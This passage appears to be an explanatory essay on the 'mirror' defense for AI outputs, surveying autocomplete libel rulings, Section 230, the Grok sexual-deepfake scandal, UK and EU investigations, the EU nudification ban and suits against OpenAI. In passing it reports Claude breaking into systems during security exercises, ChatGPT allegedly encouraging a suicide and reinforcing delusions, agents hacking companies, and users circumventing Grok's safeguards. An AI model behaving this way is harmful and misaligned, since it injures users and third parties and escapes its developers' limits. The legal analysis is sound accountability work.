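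Describing a model as a mirror also gives developers no reason to limit what an agent can reach. Making sure the security exercises were cut off from the internet would have prevented Claude's break-ins, whatever the models had learned from people.

Developers can also look inside a model for warning signs that have not yet appeared in its answers. OpenAI's researchers found such a sign in the "toxic persona" feature, which a company examining only the model's replies would have missed.

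## How courts and regulators have treated the defense

Courts usually decide whether a particular company broke a particular duty, rather than who deserves blame in general. The answer can differ for two words on the same screen, as it did in a German lawsuit against Google over autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search as someone types.

### A businessman, "Scientology" and "fraud"

A German businessman who sold dietary supplements and cosmetics found that typing his name into Google produced the suggestions "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with Scientology and that nobody had accused him of fraud or investigated him for it. Matzneller (2013), in *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google “Autocomplete” Suggestions*, reports that no search result seemed to link him to either.

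Google's help pages, as quoted in an article on the legal site JD Supra, described autocomplete suggestions as "a reflection of the search activity of all web users" and of the pages in Google's index. Two courts in Cologne accepted much the same argument. According to *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries* (Raab, 2014), they reasoned that the software merely analyzed users' behavior, that users knew this, and that a suggestion therefore conveyed no message about the businessman.

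On May 14, 2013, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, disagreed, holding that people who see a name next to "fraud" will suppose that the two are connected. Google had encouraged them to think so by presenting the suggestions as other people's most common searches, which users would expect to be helpful. The mirror description hurt Google's case, because readers have more reason to believe a suggested connection when they are told that the list faithfully shows what everyone is looking up.

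The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own, because Google's software had evaluated users' behavior and produced the word combinations. According to WILMAP's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, a summary in a Stanford database, this made Google a creator of content, so it lost the protection that German law gives to companies that only store other people's information. The court treated the suggestions as Google's even though it accepted that users were the source and said that their behavior, not the autocomplete feature, created the threat to people's reputations.

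But the court limited Google's liability for false suggestions. Building autocomplete was not wrong in itself, and Google would be at fault only if it failed to take adequate precautions. The judges thought checking every suggestion in advance would make a search engine impractical to run, although they expected automatic filters for specific problems such as child pornography. In general, Google would be liable only if it knew of an unlawful suggestion and failed to remove it and keep it from coming back.

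In April 2014 the Cologne appeal court applied this rule to the two words. The businessman had emailed Google on May 4, 2010, asking it to delete "Scientology". Nine days later Google replied that the searches were created automatically and that it could not meet individual requests. The court ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology". Google had removed "Betrug" quickly, so the businessman lost on that word. He received no money for either word, because the judges did not think Google was seriously at fault.

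The premise that Google had no choice therefore held only until the email. Google was partly excused because it didn't know about the suggestion, and reflecting its users gave it no further protection. The court was also judging what was practicable in 2013. A company that already runs a classifier on every picture it generates can't easily say that checking in advance is impossible.

### Chatbots in German courts

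Later German rulings have generally been stricter with companies whose software writes the text. In February 2024, the regional court in Kiel ruled against the operator of a business-information website that had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court held that an operator who chooses to publish through software is responsible for what it publishes.

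In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over Grok's claim that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated the claim, posted by Grok's account, as xAI's own statement. A preliminary injunction follows a quick procedure and is not a final judgment.

Two months later, a Munich court considered the version of the defense that blames users. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users produce the outputs by typing the prompts and should be held responsible for them. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple requests had been enough to get the lyrics and because OpenAI had selected the training texts and designed the model.

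That was a trial court's ruling on copyright, so it does not settle who is liable for slander or abuse, but the court's reasons closely match the no-choice premise. The court emphasized that the requests were *simple*, so the result could be different when a user has to work hard to get around a safeguard.

### Repeating a libel

English and American libel law give the defense little support, even when a chatbot only repeated something false that a person had already written. Under both, someone who repeats a libel is generally liable as if they had made the accusation themselves. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, an English case of 1964, Lord Reid said that repeating someone else's libel is "just as bad as making the statement directly".

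Suppose a newspaper accurately reports a neighbor's claim that Smith stole the club's money. To defend the report as true, the newspaper has to prove that Smith stole the money, not just that the neighbor said so.

Some exceptions in the law resemble the mirror defense. Newspapers are usually not liable for accurately reporting defamatory statements made in court or in a legislature, because the public needs to know what happens there. This exception protects accurate repetition, but only of official proceedings. Booksellers and other distributors are usually liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that something they sold was libelous. The German autocomplete rule works in a similar way.

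When a chatbot invents an accusation, the company behind it has no earlier speaker to point to, but it may still win in court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and quickly established that the story was false, and because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm. The ruling did not rest on the idea that the output reflected something people had said.

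### Section 230 and material contribution

For American websites, Congress largely reversed the repetition rule in 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A newspaper that prints a libelous letter can owe damages, but a website that hosts the same letter as a user's post generally can't, even if it knows about the libel. The section has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright, but it is probably the closest any legislature has come to enacting the mirror defense.

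Section 230's protection ends when the service helps create the content. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Taken literally, this could include a website that fixes a comma in a user's post. Courts therefore read this more narrowly and ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

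The leading case, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2008, concerned Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them through menus, then used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the menus or the matching, because the site had designed them. It also held that the law did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box, because a user who typed a bigoted preference there had supplied everything unlawful about it.

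A defendant that loses the immunity can still win the case. Four years later, the same court ruled for the site, deciding that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

In 2016 an American appeals court reached nearly the opposite result from the German autocomplete ruling. Google's search results had shown Colin O'Kroley's name next to words about indecency with a child, because the preview ran together text from two unrelated court cases. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated editing did not contribute materially to the alleged libel. In both cases Google's software had combined other people's words into a false impression, but German law made Google responsible for the result once it knew about it.

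It is much less clear whether Section 230 covers text or pictures that a model generates. The test suggests some likely answers, but they are predictions, not rulings.

| What happens | Who supplies the unlawful part | Is Section 230 likely to protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot corrects the spelling in a libel that the user typed | The user | Probably |
| A chatbot quotes a libel from a web page and names the page | The page's author | Possibly, since this resembles a search result |
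| A chatbot turns a vague rumor into a definite accusation | Mostly the chatbot | Doubtful |
| A chatbot invents a crime in reply to a neutral question | The chatbot | Unlikely |
| An image editor makes an illegal picture from an ordinary photograph | The user asks for it, and the editor makes it | Doubtful |

A company's best argument for protection under Section 230 is that its model assembles output from other people's writing at other people's request, which makes it a more elaborate version of the tool for which the law protected Google in 2016. The argument is strongest when the model quotes and weak when it invents, as with the claim that Walters embezzled money, which appeared nowhere in the training text. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023,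 but these remarks do not bind courts.

American companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, and let most of the claims go ahead. The parties later settled, so the court never made a final ruling on the argument.

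Some points are better settled. Section 230 doesn't protect what a company says about its own product, because the law covers only information that someone else provided. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress made the duty to remove content depend on notice, as the German court did.

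### Grok's image editor

The largest test so far of the user version of the defense involves images made with Grok. In December 2025, X built Grok's image-editing tools into the social network, so a user could have Grok alter a photograph from a stranger's post and then share the result there. Users quickly began making sexualized pictures of real people, including children.

When Britain opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, X referred the BBC to its statement from earlier that month, which said that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (*Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, Indonesia Tribune, 2026). X also limited some image features to paying users and later announced technical blocks on edits of real people. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a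 paywall changes who can request a picture but doesn't settle which pictures the tool should make.

The best-known measure of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors social media. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days, starting on December 29. It judged that 101 of them were sexualized images that appeared to show children. If the same share holds for the full set, the total is

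101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" that many, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. Reviewers had to judge ages by eye, and sampling error alone allows for anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end is a very large number for 11 days. The group's larger estimate, about 3 million sexualized images of all kinds, was based on a broad definition and did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented.

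In July 2026 xAI began suing users, acting on its January statement. If the users did what xAI alleges, they deserve to lose, but a judgment against them would not show that xAI took reasonable care.

Other people have sued the company, through class actions in the United States and a claim in the High Court in London. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company failed to use "industry-standard guardrails" and that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. These remain allegations. The second, if true, would matter a great deal for the no-choice premise, because it concerns data that the company selected.

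Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok on November 23, 2026, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The states also sued X and two companies formerly named xAI and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states rely on consumer-protection law.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged deception | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks | The companies gave misleading assurances about safety and did not disclose known, significant defects |
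| Claim about the product itself | None | Offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable trade practice |
| Main remedies sought | A court order, repayment to consumers, the return of gains, and penalties | A permanent court order, the return of gains, and penalties |
| Maximum penalty for each willful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the companies treated the lack of safeguards as "a feature, not a bug" and advertised it as "spicy mode". Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. No court has ruled on either state's allegations.

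The company answered with the user version of the defense. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the people responsible broke its terms of service by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and kept testing them as abusers changed their methods.

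A court can test that answer by examining how much effort users needed to get the pictures. If most of the pictures required elaborate tricks, the company can fairly argue that it took precautions and determined people defeated them, but if ordinary requests were enough, there was little to circumvent. The number of pictures made in 11 days suggests that many people found it easy, but the sample does not show how anyone obtained them. The company's internal logs probably contain that information.

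The answer also does not address part of the states' case. A consumer-protection claim depends largely on what the company told the public about its safeguards and whether it was true. Users did not write those assurances, so Section 230 is also unlikely to help with this part of the case, though the companies may well raise it against Oregon's claim about the product.

### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

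Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has been investigating X since January 12 under the Online Safety Act. The act requires a platform to assess the risk that people will use it for certain crimes, take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering the illegal material, and remove that material quickly once it knows about it. It doesn't require Ofcom to decide whether X or its users made the pictures.

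The same act has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The act covers material that users share with one another or find through a search, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. The act could therefore cover a picture on X but not an identical one from the same model in the Grok app. British criminal law still applies to the user, and since February 6, 2026, it has been illegal to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

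According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom planned to test both services in February and March using accounts it controlled. On October 14 it narrowed the investigation. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), published by Ofcom, says Ofcom had found age-restricted pornography reaching some accounts whose owners had not proved their age. X fixed this, so Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography without making findings and focused on illegal content.

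Ofcom's investigation remains open. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate investigation in February into how xAI developed Grok and how X used it, including whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful edits of people's pictures. That question is close to the no-choice premise.

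The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for and reduce serious risks in their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as low risk.

X might argue that Grok is a separate service and did not belong in the reports. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3. If platforms can leave their chatbots out of the assessment, they can later say that nobody had identified the danger.

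Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a year Grok ended with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. If the reports are accurate, the company will find it harder to show that it did what it reasonably could, though a small team doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

### The European ban on nudification tools

While these investigations continued, the EU wrote a rule specifically for such systems. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit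 for small firms.

Lawmakers had to decide what to do about general-purpose systems that people can misuse. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, prohibits a provider from putting a system on the market in two situations. One is that the provider intends the system to make such material. The other has two parts, both of which must be true:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features, and getting it does not require significant technical changes.
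- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This rule comes close to making the no-choice premise a legal test. A provider can't defend itself just by showing that a user asked for the picture, because the rule requires it to expect that some users will. But it does have a defense if it had good safeguards and somebody defeated them by substantially altering the system.

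The regulation's preamble explains what counts as adequate. It lists measures at nearly every stage of development, including cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, checking requests and outputs, and acting on complaints. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. A company that claims it could have done nothing more will therefore have to explain what its competitors were doing. The preamble makes allowance for developers that release models for anyone to download, since they are less able to correct misuse afterward.

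The rule is more lenient toward organizations that use a system, which the act calls deployers. They break it only if they use the system *for the purpose* of making the banned material, so an advertising agency whose software produces such a picture by accident has not broken the rule. The act does not count people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional reasons as deployers, so someone who makes an abusive picture at home would normally be dealt with under criminal law. The act expressly allows such prosecutions.

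The ban doesn't cover stereotypes, hateful text or cartoons, and it is too new for anyone to know how strictly regulators will apply it. On December 3, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule and would rather it enforced the ones it already had.

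### OpenAI and the argument from misuse

OpenAI has stated the user version of the defense more explicitly than almost any other company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its formal response that November, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

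Lawyers often list every possible defense at the start of a case to avoid losing any, so this list may be a poor guide to which argument OpenAI would stress at trial. The terms on the list also differ in legal effect. In American product-liability law, misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Breaking the terms of service may count against a user, but it does not make the behavior unforeseeable. A company usually bans something because it expects some people to do it. OpenAI therefore has most to gain by proving that the misuse was unforeseeable, but that is also the hardest claim on its list to prove when the users are distressed people confiding in a chatbot.

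On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. If the states prove their claim about the design, it would weaken the argument that ChatGPT only reflects its users, because the agreeableness that made its responses harmful would have come from OpenAI.

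Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also say the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. Some of their allegations concern AI agents that hacked other companies, and the misuse argument hardly applies to those.

In its public reply to the states, OpenAI cited what it called "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said that no system can be perfect. It did not blame users. Platformer (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that the company has added strong protections over the past year.

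The argument that these people were already in crisis is again the user version of the mirror defense, and it may be correct for some of them. A court would have to consider each person's history and whether the chatbot made things worse. The argument is weaker against a consumer-protection claim. Like the Grok suits, these cases may depend on whether judges and juries think the company told the truth about its product.

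The new protections could help OpenAI show that it takes safety seriously, but they could also show that it could have offered more protection earlier. All the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from improving their products. They often make an exception when the company claims that the improvement was not feasible at the time. If OpenAI argued that it could have done nothing more, the states might therefore be allowed to show the jury the protections it added later.
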